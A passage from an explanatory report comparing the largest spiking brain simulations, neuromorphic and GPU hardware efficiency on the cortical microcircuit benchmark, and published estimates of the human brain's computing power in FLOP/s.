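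The figures for larger networks are estimates, because the computing centre's rules did not allow bigger runs. The team had four GPUs build their share of a much larger network, as if thousands of other GPUs were building the rest. This showed how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take. At sizes the team could check, the estimated construction times were within 10 per cent of the measured ones. The team concluded that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses and would take about a minute and a half to set them up.

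The projection for JUPITER, a newer machine at the Jülich Research Centre, goes further, to 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. That would be 87 times the neurons and 39 times the synapses of the largest completed run. The memory calculation looks sound. JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, so each would hold some 4.2 billion synapses, and Leonardo's GPUs, which have less memory, held 3.8 billion each in one set of tests. But the four-GPU method never simulates activity, because there is no complete network to send spikes through, so the projection doesn't include a real-time factor.

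The description "the size of the human cortex" is also approximate. The projected network has 5,000 synapses per neuron, fewer than half as many as the network that was run. Golosio and colleagues say Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, about a tenth of the number in the human cortex. By that estimate, the projected network's 10^14 synapses would be less than a third of the human number.

The team projected that a network matching the cortex could run on JUPITER, but the network it actually ran, on Leonardo, was much smaller. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported the projection as a demonstration. The article quotes Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, as saying that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". That is a good reason to attempt the full-size run, but it leaves open which abilities the larger network would have.

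Searches in early December 2026 found no report of a full-size brain simulation on JUPITER. According to *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* (小泵, 2026), a conference showcase in June included four projects that use the machine, but the one about the brain maps its cells. *CerebroSim*'s September survey of the largest simulations does not mention a JUPITER run either.

### A hundred trillion synapses on LineShine

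By then, a simulation on a different machine had exceeded the projected size. *CerebroSim* reports a simulation of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, in Shenzhen. Like the Fudan model, it takes its layout from brain scans. It does not include synaptic learning because the researchers judged there was too little biological evidence to set the learning rules for a whole brain.

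The program can either store synapses or regenerate them from random numbers. Regenerating them cut memory use to about a fifth in a test on 144 nodes, but it is unclear which method the full run used. LineShine had enough memory for either. The whole model fitted on as few as 4,608 nodes, whose combined memory is about 26 bytes per synapse, and it ran almost four times faster on 18,432 nodes. The microcircuit soon stops getting faster as nodes are added, but in this model every node still had millions of neurons to update.

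The run sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the peak capacity of the nodes it used. The computation took around 2,900 seconds, but the paper does not give the amount of biological time simulated, so the real-time factor cannot be calculated.

There is little evidence yet about how faithful the model is. The researchers show spikes from 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of it, and describe the normal one as more stable. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals.

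### The runs compared

All the rows below are completed runs, so the JUPITER projection is not among them.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Synapses stored individually? | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | Point | No, regenerated | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Point | Yes | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | About 12,000 |
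| IBM Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point | As on/off switches | Sequoia, 1.6 million cores | 1,542 |
| NEST, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | Yes | K, 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | About 6 trillion | Point | Unclear | K, 82,944 nodes | 416 or 578 |
| Fudan Digital Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | Accounts differ | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
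| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Unclear | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |
| Golosio and colleagues, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | Yes | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | Published only as a graph |
| *CerebroSim*, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Unclear | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not given |

A run's neuron count poorly predicts its other figures in the table. Four of the runs have between 68 and 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, but their synapse counts differ by a factor of more than 150. The table gives real-time factors for three of these runs, ranging from 65 to 4.3 million.

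Speed can differ just as much between smaller networks of similar size. A 2019 model of a cat's cerebellum in Lu and colleagues' survey had 1 billion neurons and ran slightly faster than real time on 1,280 processors. The network NEST simulated on K had less than twice as many neurons and ran about 3,000 times slower. The cerebellum model used time steps ten times as long, and its neurons presumably had far fewer synapses.

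Synapse counts are a better guide, but they leave out the detail inside each cell. Golosio and colleagues also simulated the vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, using 4.1 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as in the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku. The macaque simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. The mouse cortex simulation used 145,728 nodes and ran half as fast. The two machines and programs are too different for an exact comparison, but most of the extra computation must come from the hundreds of compartments in each simulated mouse neuron.

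The wiring of a simulated brain affects how fast the simulation runs, even when the numbers of neurons and connections stay the same. Lu and colleagues simulated 15 billion neurons with 100 inputs each on 1,000 GPUs, first with connections based on brain scans and then with each voxel connected to only two neighbours. The simplified network ran much faster because each GPU had to send spikes to at most two others.

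Wang and Aimone ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge from now on, a question close to the one Markram and IBM argued about in 2009. They note that synapses account for most of the computing resources used in today's simulations, but suspect that neurons could overtake them once models include learning and branching cells. If so, the existing human-sized runs would be a poor basis for estimating the resources a more faithful simulation would need, or the brain's computing rate. None of the runs with 68 billion neurons or more has branching cells, and the fastest of those with a known real-time factor was 65 times slower than real time.

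## Efficiency gains and neuromorphic roadmaps

The largest brain simulations are hard to compare because almost every team ran a different network. The cortical microcircuit model has stayed the same since 2014, so its results show more clearly how fast computers are improving at brain simulation. In 2018, NEST needed 2.5 seconds on ordinary processors to simulate one second of the model's activity. In 2026, four Graphcore chips needed 0.044 seconds, and the reported energy per synaptic event was about 750 times lower.

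### The microcircuit race

Senk and colleagues review the results up to 2023 and describe them as a race in which real time was a psychologically important barrier. The table shows some of the main steps. The process node, given in nanometres (nm), is the chip industry's name for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers go with smaller transistors.

| Year | System | Process node | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
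|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST on 12 computers | 22 nm | 2.5 | 9,900 nanojoules |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 130 nm | 1.0 | 600 nanojoules |
| 2023 | GeNN on one Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 5 nm | 0.27 | 74 nanojoules |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards | 28 nm | 0.05 | 48 nanojoules |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 7 nm | 0.044 | 13 nanojoules (chips only) |

The first row makes the energy saving look larger than it was. When van Albada and colleagues ran NEST on three computers instead of twelve, it was slower but used only 5,800 nanojoules per event. Also in 2018, Knight and Nowotny ran the network on a single GPU in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, and Senk and colleagues list 470 nanojoules per event for that run. Compared with that figure, the energy per event has fallen 36-fold in eight years.

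SpiNNaker went from 20 times slower than real time to real time in about a year, on the same type of chip. In its first software, each core simulated 80 neurons and processed all their incoming spikes. For the 2019 run, the team split the spike processing among several cores, synchronised the cores better, and changed the neurons' starting voltages so that fewer fired in the first step. The new version ran on twelve boards instead of six, so energy per event fell only tenfold while speed rose twentyfold.

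The neuroAIx system is a cluster of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Its designers addressed delays in computation, memory and communication separately. They built circuits that only update neurons, and fetched synapse data directly from memory before it was needed, bypassing any processor core. They also linked distant boards directly, so that spikes pass through fewer boards on the way. But a new neuron model often requires a new circuit design. Schöfmann and colleagues avoided this by using a commercial chip that runs ordinary software, so a new model compiles in seconds. Their record is only 11 per cent faster than the one neuroAIx set three years earlier.

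The energy saving between those two systems is also uncertain, because the neuroAIx figure covers whole boards with their external memory. The choice of what to count can make a large difference. The designers of a 2024 single-FPGA version of the benchmark reported 21 nanojoules per event, but 9 when they estimated the power of the programmable circuits alone. Papers also sometimes repeat old estimates. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) lists an IBM cluster of FPGAs at 783 nanojoules, although Senk and colleagues had remeasured it at 284.

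### Process nodes and chip layout

For ordinary CPUs and GPUs, Senk and colleagues found that the real-time factor falls roughly with the square of the process node. Halving the length and width of every transistor lets a manufacturer fit four times as many on a chip of the same area. If the program can keep four times as many processing units busy, the run takes a quarter of the time. If the chip also draws the same power, the run uses a quarter of the energy. This would explain why speed and energy use have improved at about the same rate.

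Both conditions are shaky. Senk and colleagues note that the assumption about power has become less and less accurate since the 65 nm generation, and node names no longer match any physical length on the chip. The rule describes the trend across a handful of machines, but individual results vary widely around it, so it is a poor guide to the next machine. It predicts a 5.8-fold gain in speed between 12 nm and 5 nm. GeNN ran 6.8 times faster on a 5 nm GPU than on a 12 nm one, but the GPU version of NEST ran only 2.7 times faster. The software also changed between runs.

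Dedicated hardware does far better than this trend. Extrapolating the trend back from the RTX 4090 gives speeds about 180 times slower than real time for SpiNNaker's 130 nm chips and about 8.5 times slower for a 28 nm system like neuroAIx. SpiNNaker actually ran in real time, and neuroAIx ran twenty times faster than real time. Part of the advantage comes from using many chips, which the comparison ignores. But neuroAIx also used less energy per event than the GPU, even though its transistors were several generations older.

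The likely reason is that ordinary processors are slowed by waiting for synapse data and messages, and smaller transistors do little to shorten those waits. SpiNNaker's network is built for very small messages and copies one spike to many destinations along the way. Keeping the synapses beside the cores also helps a great deal, as the Graphcore results show. At 7 nm the rule predicts a real-time factor of 0.53, which is exactly what NEST achieved on two computers with 7 nm AMD processors, and the Graphcore chips were twelve times faster than that.

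Senk and colleagues think that CPUs and GPUs will struggle to reach a factor of 0.1 without major progress in algorithms. Applied to SpiNNaker and neuroAIx, the same square law gives 0.01, or a hundred times real time, at about 13 nm in both cases. Manufacturers passed that node years ago, so the transistors needed already exist. The projection assumes that communication between the chips speeds up as well, and it has no result behind it yet. (CPU makers, meanwhile, have a new reason to care about this work. According to EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, the test suite that the industry uses to compare processors has included NEST since May 2026.)

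### The energy of a simulated cortex

A network with 10^14 synapses is roughly the size projected for the JUPITER supercomputer. At the benchmark's rate of about 3.2 events per synapse per second, it would deliver about 3.2 × 10^14 events a second. Multiplying this by the energy per event gives the power needed to run the network in real time.

| Source of the figure | Energy per event | Power for 10^14 synapses |
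|---|---|---|
| NEST, 2018 | 9.9 microjoules | 3 gigawatts |
| neuroAIx, 2023 | 48 nanojoules | 15 megawatts |
| Graphcore chips, 2026 | 13 nanojoules | 4 megawatts |
| Living cortex, upper estimate | 760 femtojoules | 240 watts |
| Living cortex, lower estimate | 19 femtojoules | 6 watts |

Three gigawatts is about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Real machines would not run at exactly the brain's speed, so their power draw and running time would differ. About 330,000 copies of the microcircuit would make up 10^14 synapses. Running them on Graphcore hardware would take 1.3 million chips, which would draw about 95 megawatts in total and simulate each second of activity in 0.044 seconds.

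The upper figure for living cortex, 240 watts, can't be right, because it is about ten times what an entire human brain uses. Van Albada and colleagues divided the power that cortex consumes, about 0.15 watts for every 200 million neurons, by the number of synaptic events. If the neurons fire four times a second, the result is 19 femtojoules per event. Some recordings suggest that many cortical neurons are almost silent, and at an average of 0.1 spikes a second the same power gives 760 femtojoules. The 240-watt figure wrongly multiplies 760 femtojoules, which assumes 0.1 spikes a second, by three events a second. At the benchmark's firing rate, the calculation gives about 23 femtojoules per event, or 7.5 watts for the whole network. The Graphcore chips would need roughly half a million times as much power.

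All the machine figures in the table treat the cortex as a set of separate microcircuits, so they leave out the energy needed to link the machines together. In real tissue, about half of each neuron's synapses come from outside its own square millimetre, so many spikes would have to travel between chips. Al Hafiz and Podobas measured the effect at the smallest possible scale. Half of the microcircuit used 49 nanojoules per event on one FPGA card. When they split the same network across two cards, it ran 1.4 times faster but used 84 nanojoules per event. The full microcircuit on two cards used 73. Nobody knows how this penalty would grow across hundreds of thousands of devices, but 4 megawatts should be treated as a minimum for this hardware.

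The microcircuit had the same neurons, synapses and firing rates in 2018 and 2026, so the 750-fold change in the energy used to simulate it came entirely from hardware and software. An estimate of how much computing a piece of cortex requires, if based on the 2018 figure, would mostly have reflected the efficiency of NEST and a cluster of Intel processors.

### Neuromorphic systems and their stated capacities

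Neuromorphic hardware is supposed to close the remaining gap. Its makers usually give its size in neurons and its speed in synaptic operations per second, and most of these figures are what the machine could reach under favourable conditions.

Intel says its Hala Point system, presented in 2024, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Its stated peak is 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, slightly more than the 3.2 × 10^14 events in the cortex calculation. But it has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron, and holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 Hala Points. At full power those would draw 2 megawatts, again not counting the connections between them.

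If Hala Point could deliver its peak rate at its maximum power, each operation would use about 7 picojoules, almost 2,000 times less than an event on the Graphcore chips. But an operation is not equivalent to an event. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that the Loihi family of chips, to which Hala Point's belong, restricts the precision of the weights, the delays and the behaviour of the neurons. An operation on a simplified synapse in ideal conditions should use less energy than an average event in the benchmark, which also includes the energy used for updating silent neurons and during idle time.

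Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth in December 2023, with a capacity of 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, which it compared to estimates for the human brain. Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey in August 2025. The university says it has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts. That is about 50 synapses per neuron, against 3,900 in the microcircuit. The figures for both machines are also capacities, not measurements taken while running a brain-like network.

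More measurements are available for SpiNNaker2, the successor to the Manchester chip. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip with 152 cores can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and process over 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, and that it draws between 0.24 and 2.2 watts depending on the workload. At 2.2 watts and that event rate, each event would take about 1.2 nanojoules. But the team used time steps of 1 ms, ten times as long as the benchmark's, and kept every synapse in the chip's own 19.8 megabytes of memory. At seven bytes per synapse, as in the Graphcore program, the microcircuit would fill more than a hundred chips. The boards also have external memory, but the software for spiking networks does not support it yet.

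Scholze and colleagues also tested the chip on a complete task, using a network of 7,859 neurons to recognise hand gestures from an event camera. The chip classified 92 per cent of the gestures correctly, compared with 94 per cent for the original network in ordinary software, which was given longer recordings. Simulating one second took 1.02 joules at full clock speed, and 0.74 joules when each core switched to its faster setting only after receiving many spikes. Running every core at the slow setting took 2.01 joules, because the simulation lasted three times as long.

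Small workloads can make neuromorphic chips look extraordinarily efficient. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a SpiNNaker2 chip used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules for simulations that used 2.1 to 2.6 joules on a CPU and 15 to 18 joules on a consumer GPU. The GPU therefore used at least 18,000 times as much energy as the SpiNNaker2 chip, but this is close to the worst case for a GPU, because a small network leaves most of its thousands of processing units idle. These figures also exclude the energy used to load the network and read out the results, which was ten to a hundred times higher for the SpiNNaker2 system than for the CPU or GPU.

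In BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, each neuron is an analogue circuit in which a real voltage rises, leaks away and triggers a spike, so no processor has to calculate the voltage step by step. The circuits are much faster than living membranes, and the system runs 10,000 times faster than real time. One wafer (a disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into separate chips) has 43 million synapses, a seventh of what the microcircuit needs, so Senk and colleagues left BrainScaleS out of their main comparison. A reduced version of the microcircuit running on BrainScaleS, which uses 180 nm technology, used at most 12 nanojoules per event, about the same as on the Graphcore chips. The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips.

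### What the roadmaps promised

Forecasts for neuromorphic machines have tended to come true late or only in part. In 2018 van Albada and colleagues expected that better software would let the original SpiNNaker run the microcircuit in real time on half a board, at 30 nanojoules per event. It reached real time a year later, but used twelve boards and 600 nanojoules per event, twenty times the predicted energy.

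SpiNNaker2 was planned as a machine with 10 million cores. In 2024, HPCwire's *SpiNNcloud Systems Launches SpiNNaker2 to Advance Neuromorphic Computing for AI Systems* reported the maker's claim that the platform in Dresden could emulate at least 10 billion neurons. eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* described the machine under construction there as a half-size version, for up to 5 billion. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) announced that this machine went into operation in April 2025 with 35,000 chips and just over 5 million cores. Two months later, the abstract of a NEST Conference talk, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), still described its main use as a future one, saying it "will allow" real-time simulation of up to 5 billion neurons. In July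 2026, Scholze and colleagues wrote that the software for using the machine at large scale was under development.

A SpiNNaker2 chip holds about nine times as many neurons as its predecessor in the same area, close to the tenfold gain its designers had hoped for. If all 35,000 chips could work at the rate measured on one, they would process about 6 × 10^13 synaptic events a second, a fifth of the rate in the cortex calculation. Developers would have to write a good deal of software before anyone could test that.

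Neuron counts can also vary by source. SpiNNcloud (2025), the company that sells these systems, says a SpiNNaker2 machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States can hold 150 to 180 million neurons. BeBeez reported a company figure of at least 10.5 billion neurons for another system, which has about 4,320 chips and is intended for drug discovery. At the 150,000 neurons per chip that Scholze and colleagues give, that system would hold about 650 million. The larger figure implies 16,000 neurons on every core, which leaves each neuron about eight bytes of the core's own memory, barely enough for one synapse. A system might reach that figure by using very simple neurons and storing their connections in external memory, but the count would not be comparable with the one for Sandia.

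Intel has a better record on size. Its Pohoiki Springs system of 2020 had a stated capacity of 100 million neurons, and Hala Point has more than eleven times that. Intel called Hala Point the first of a new family of research systems, according to EEJournal. Reports of a successor chip called "Loihi 3" have since circulated, but no Intel announcement supports them, and Scholze and colleagues still used Loihi 2 for their comparison in 2026. Mike Davies, who directs Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, told ZDNET (*Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons*) that neuromorphic systems should gain new abilities with scale, as language models have. This is a hope about future experiments, and building a system that can hold a billion neurons does not provide a method for training them.

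### Training large models

No one has published an example of a neuromorphic machine training a large model that competes with those trained on GPUs. In an interview for *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?* (Ward-Foxton, 2023), Davies named training methods and immature software among the obstacles. The results since then are small. In one experiment that Scholze and colleagues describe, SpiNNaker2 trained a spiking network with 31 per cent of the energy per step that an RTX 4070 GPU needed. In another, it learned to recognise spoken keywords with an eighth of the energy of an Nvidia V100, corrected for how much of each device was in use, but it took much longer. The team trained the gesture network on conventional hardware and then converted it for the chip.

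Running a language model is easier than training one. A small model with event-based units used 65 millijoules per inference on SpiNNaker2 and 1.19 joules on an Nvidia A100, though SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long. The test gave the GPU one input at a time, whereas a commercial service normally processes many together, which reduces the energy used per input. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey has also run a version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but running the model is not the same as training it.

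The layer-by-layer tests on SpiNNaker2 suggest why training is so much harder. For a small layer that multiplies a single vector by a matrix, the chip used about a twentieth of the A100's energy. For the larger of two matrix-by-matrix multiplications, it used four times as much energy as the A100 and took about 700 times as long, mostly because it had to move data to and from external memory. Training today's large models consists largely of matrix-by-matrix multiplications, on far bigger matrices. Scholze and colleagues expect the chip's advantage to come from new algorithms in which most units are inactive most of the time, and they don't present it as a rival to GPUs for training today's large models. The comparison could change if those algorithms come to match today's models, but nobody has yet shown that they do at large scale.

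### The pace of AI chips

The hardware used to train large models is growing faster than neuromorphic hardware. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, it grows tenfold in two and a half years. Intel's largest neuromorphic system grew about 1.8-fold a year between 2020 and 2024. The biggest SpiNNaker machine grew from one million cores in 2018 to five million in 2025, or about 1.3-fold a year.

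These rates measure different things. Epoch AI's figure combines improvements in chips with growth in their number, and so reflects company spending. The neuromorphic figures describe single research machines that few people have tried to mass-produce. Energy per event in the microcircuit allows a closer comparison of efficiency. It fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year from 2018 to 2026, depending on which 2018 result is used as the baseline. The efficiency of spiking simulation has therefore improved at a respectable rate, mostly on commercial chips or FPGAs.

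Hala Point has far less computing capacity than the clusters used to train large AI models. ZDNET gives its peak for conventional neural networks as 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about what ten H100 chips can do. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

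## From synaptic events to the brain's computing power

The usual way to express a brain's activity as a rate of arithmetic is to count its synaptic events and multiply by the operations that each one costs:

C = S × r × c

S is the number of synapses, r is the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and c is the number of FLOP a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one arriving spike. The result, C, is in FLOP/s. The table applies the formula to the ranges Carlsmith used in the 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The middle column uses the geometric midpoint of each range.

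| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses (S) | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second (r) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second (S × r) | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per event (c) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s (C) | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

The results span a factor of 10,000. Uncertain measurements of the brain account for a factor of 100, and c accounts for the other factor of 100. Nobody can measure c directly, because it depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters.

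### Firing rates and the cost of a spike

Spikes use energy, and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the brain's energy budget to estimate in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times a second on average, or 0.94 times if every assumption errs towards spikes using less energy. Carlsmith cites Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) puts that limit at 3.1. Recordings often show faster firing, but electrodes may pick up the most active cells disproportionately.

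Many older estimates assumed much higher firing rates. In 1989, Ralph Merkle assumed 10 spikes a second and estimated about 10^16 operations a second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes and estimated about 10^17 operations. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 spikes and estimated about 2 × 10^16 operations. At one spike a second, Bostrom's total would be a hundred times lower.

The simplest value for c is 1. If a spike just raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, one addition reproduces its effect, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Higher values account for how a spike's effect builds up and fades. In 2010, Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 40 FLOP for that process alone. His total, which included learning and firing decisions, was at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

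The estimate must also include computation in the neurons themselves, since each has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of the study, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. With 10^11 neurons, that again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The formula includes computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, or 1,000 to 10,000 for every synaptic event at Carlsmith's firing rates. Carlsmith regards the updates between spikes as an engineering problem, not as something the brain's abilities depend on. Several of the highest estimates for simple spiking models seem to include them.

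### Estimates from retinas, supercomputers and heat

Carlsmith calls the approach above the mechanistic method because it adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The study also considers three other methods, which start from a task the brain performs, the brain's communication, and its energy use.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as well as the retina does takes about 10^9 calculations a second, and he scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Deep neural networks that predict its output more fully use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The scaling is also uncertain, because the brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for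 the retina therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, and the deep networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Kurzweil made similar estimates in 2005. He estimated 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain based on software that locates sounds, and 10^15 based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10^8 calculations a second. He also gave an upper estimate of 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to preserve a personality, allowing 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to account for the branches of the receiving neuron.

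Image recognition gives some of the lowest estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith notes that one efficient classifier uses 10^9 FLOP per picture and that people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so simple scaling would put the whole brain at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. However, the visual cortex does far more than sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and these classifiers fail on some altered images that people recognise easily.

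AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page from a group that studies AI forecasting, estimates the brain's computing power from how much communication happens within it. Engineers rate some supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a machine can follow the links in a large network. In a brain, a traversed edge is a spike passing through a synapse, and AI Impacts puts the human brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The eight supercomputers it compared had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar, and there is no obvious reason why it should be, since the supercomputers' ratio reflects how engineers divided the budget between processors and cables.

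Erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat (Landauer's principle), which limits how many bits a brain running on 20 watts can erase each second. Sandberg puts the limit at 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second, but the minimum heat per bit at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, more than twice the value Sandberg used, so the limit should be nearer 7 × 10^21. Treating this as a limit on FLOP/s assumes that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a good model of it would need. The brain may also operate far below this limit. In one simple neuron model that Sandberg cites, a network loses about one bit per spike, which would be only 10^11 bits a second for a whole brain.

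In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom instead estimated how much computation it would take to copy a brain's internal workings at different levels of detail. They estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking network, 10^22 with the detailed electrical behaviour of cells, and 10^25 with cell chemistry as well. Participants at a workshop mostly expected a successful emulation to need a level of detail in this range. The full table runs from 10^15 to 10^43, with the top figure for tracking single molecules. Carlsmith finds the 10^18 figure inconsistent with the roadmap's own method, because multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOP and 1,000 time steps a second gives 10^19. Most of those operations would update synapses with no spike arriving.

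| Estimate | Starting point | FLOP/s, or calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Sound location; a cerebellum simulation | 10^14; 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper figure | Synaptic events at 1,000 calculations each | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation at three levels of detail | 10^18; 10^22; 10^25 |
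| AI Impacts | Communication, converted at a supercomputer's ratio | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synaptic events and firing decisions | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Sandberg, 2016 | Heat released by erasing bits | Ceiling of about 10^22 |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method and considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary. These probabilities are Carlsmith's personal judgments, formed after talking to more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another. Carlsmith warns that the selection of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers.

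### What Carlsmith takes from brain simulations

Brain simulations play a small part in this conclusion. Carlsmith lists estimates based on them in a review of earlier work but builds the main range from synapse counts, firing rates and simplified models of neurons. IBM's "cat-scale" team estimated that a human-scale simulation would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s to run in real time. Markram gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation, and later about 4 × 10^29 for one that included molecules. Izhikevich wrote that real time would take about a million processors running at 384 gigahertz. That figure appears to be scaled up from the 2005 run, which used 27 processors and was 4.3 million times slower than real time. Running it in real time would take 116 million of those processors, or a million if each were 116 times faster than a 3.3-gigahertz chip.

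Carlsmith uses Izhikevich's run mainly as an example of a simulation that lacked memory. A simulation could show that some amount of computation is enough only if it did what the brain does. No simulation has done this, even for the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers had mapped by 1986. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour.

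That failure comes from a lack of data for setting each neuron's parameters, and does not mean the worm's brain needs a great deal of computation. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons.

### Mouse and human figures from 2025

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their long report, give these requirements for running a simplified brain in real time:

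| | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | About 10^19 FLOP/s | 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) |

The human figure is 10,000 times Carlsmith's 10^15. The mouse figure also conflicts with the full report, in which Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10^14 FLOP/s for the same memory. They do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from the type of program assumed. The full report separates time-based programs, which update every neuron and synapse at each step of about 0.1 milliseconds, from event-driven ones, which compute only when spikes arrive and need at least roughly a hundred times less computation. Divided among 86 billion neurons and 10,000 steps a second, 10^19 FLOP/s is about 12,000 FLOP per neuron per step, or between 1 and 10 per synapse. So the web summary's figures seem to assume that every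 synapse is updated at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived.

*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons) gives 1 to 10 million operations a second for a neuron and its synapses. That would put the human brain at 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, also well below the web summary's total.

The memory figures are more consistent, because a program has to store every synapse, even the idle ones. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons take up 1 to 2 terabytes. Schons estimates that the simplest mouse brain simulation would need about 20 GPUs and the simplest human one about 20,000, with the GPUs in the human simulation spending most of their time moving data.

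### Two readings of one run

A single benchmark result can support either a low or a high estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2023 the GeNN simulator ran the cortical microcircuit on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and took 0.27 seconds to simulate each second of biological time. A network of 10^14 synapses is equivalent to about 330,000 copies of the microcircuit.

As in the energy calculation for a simulated cortex, a network with 10^14 synapses and the microcircuit's firing rate has about 3 × 10^14 synaptic events a second. If each event counts as one FLOP, the network needs about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

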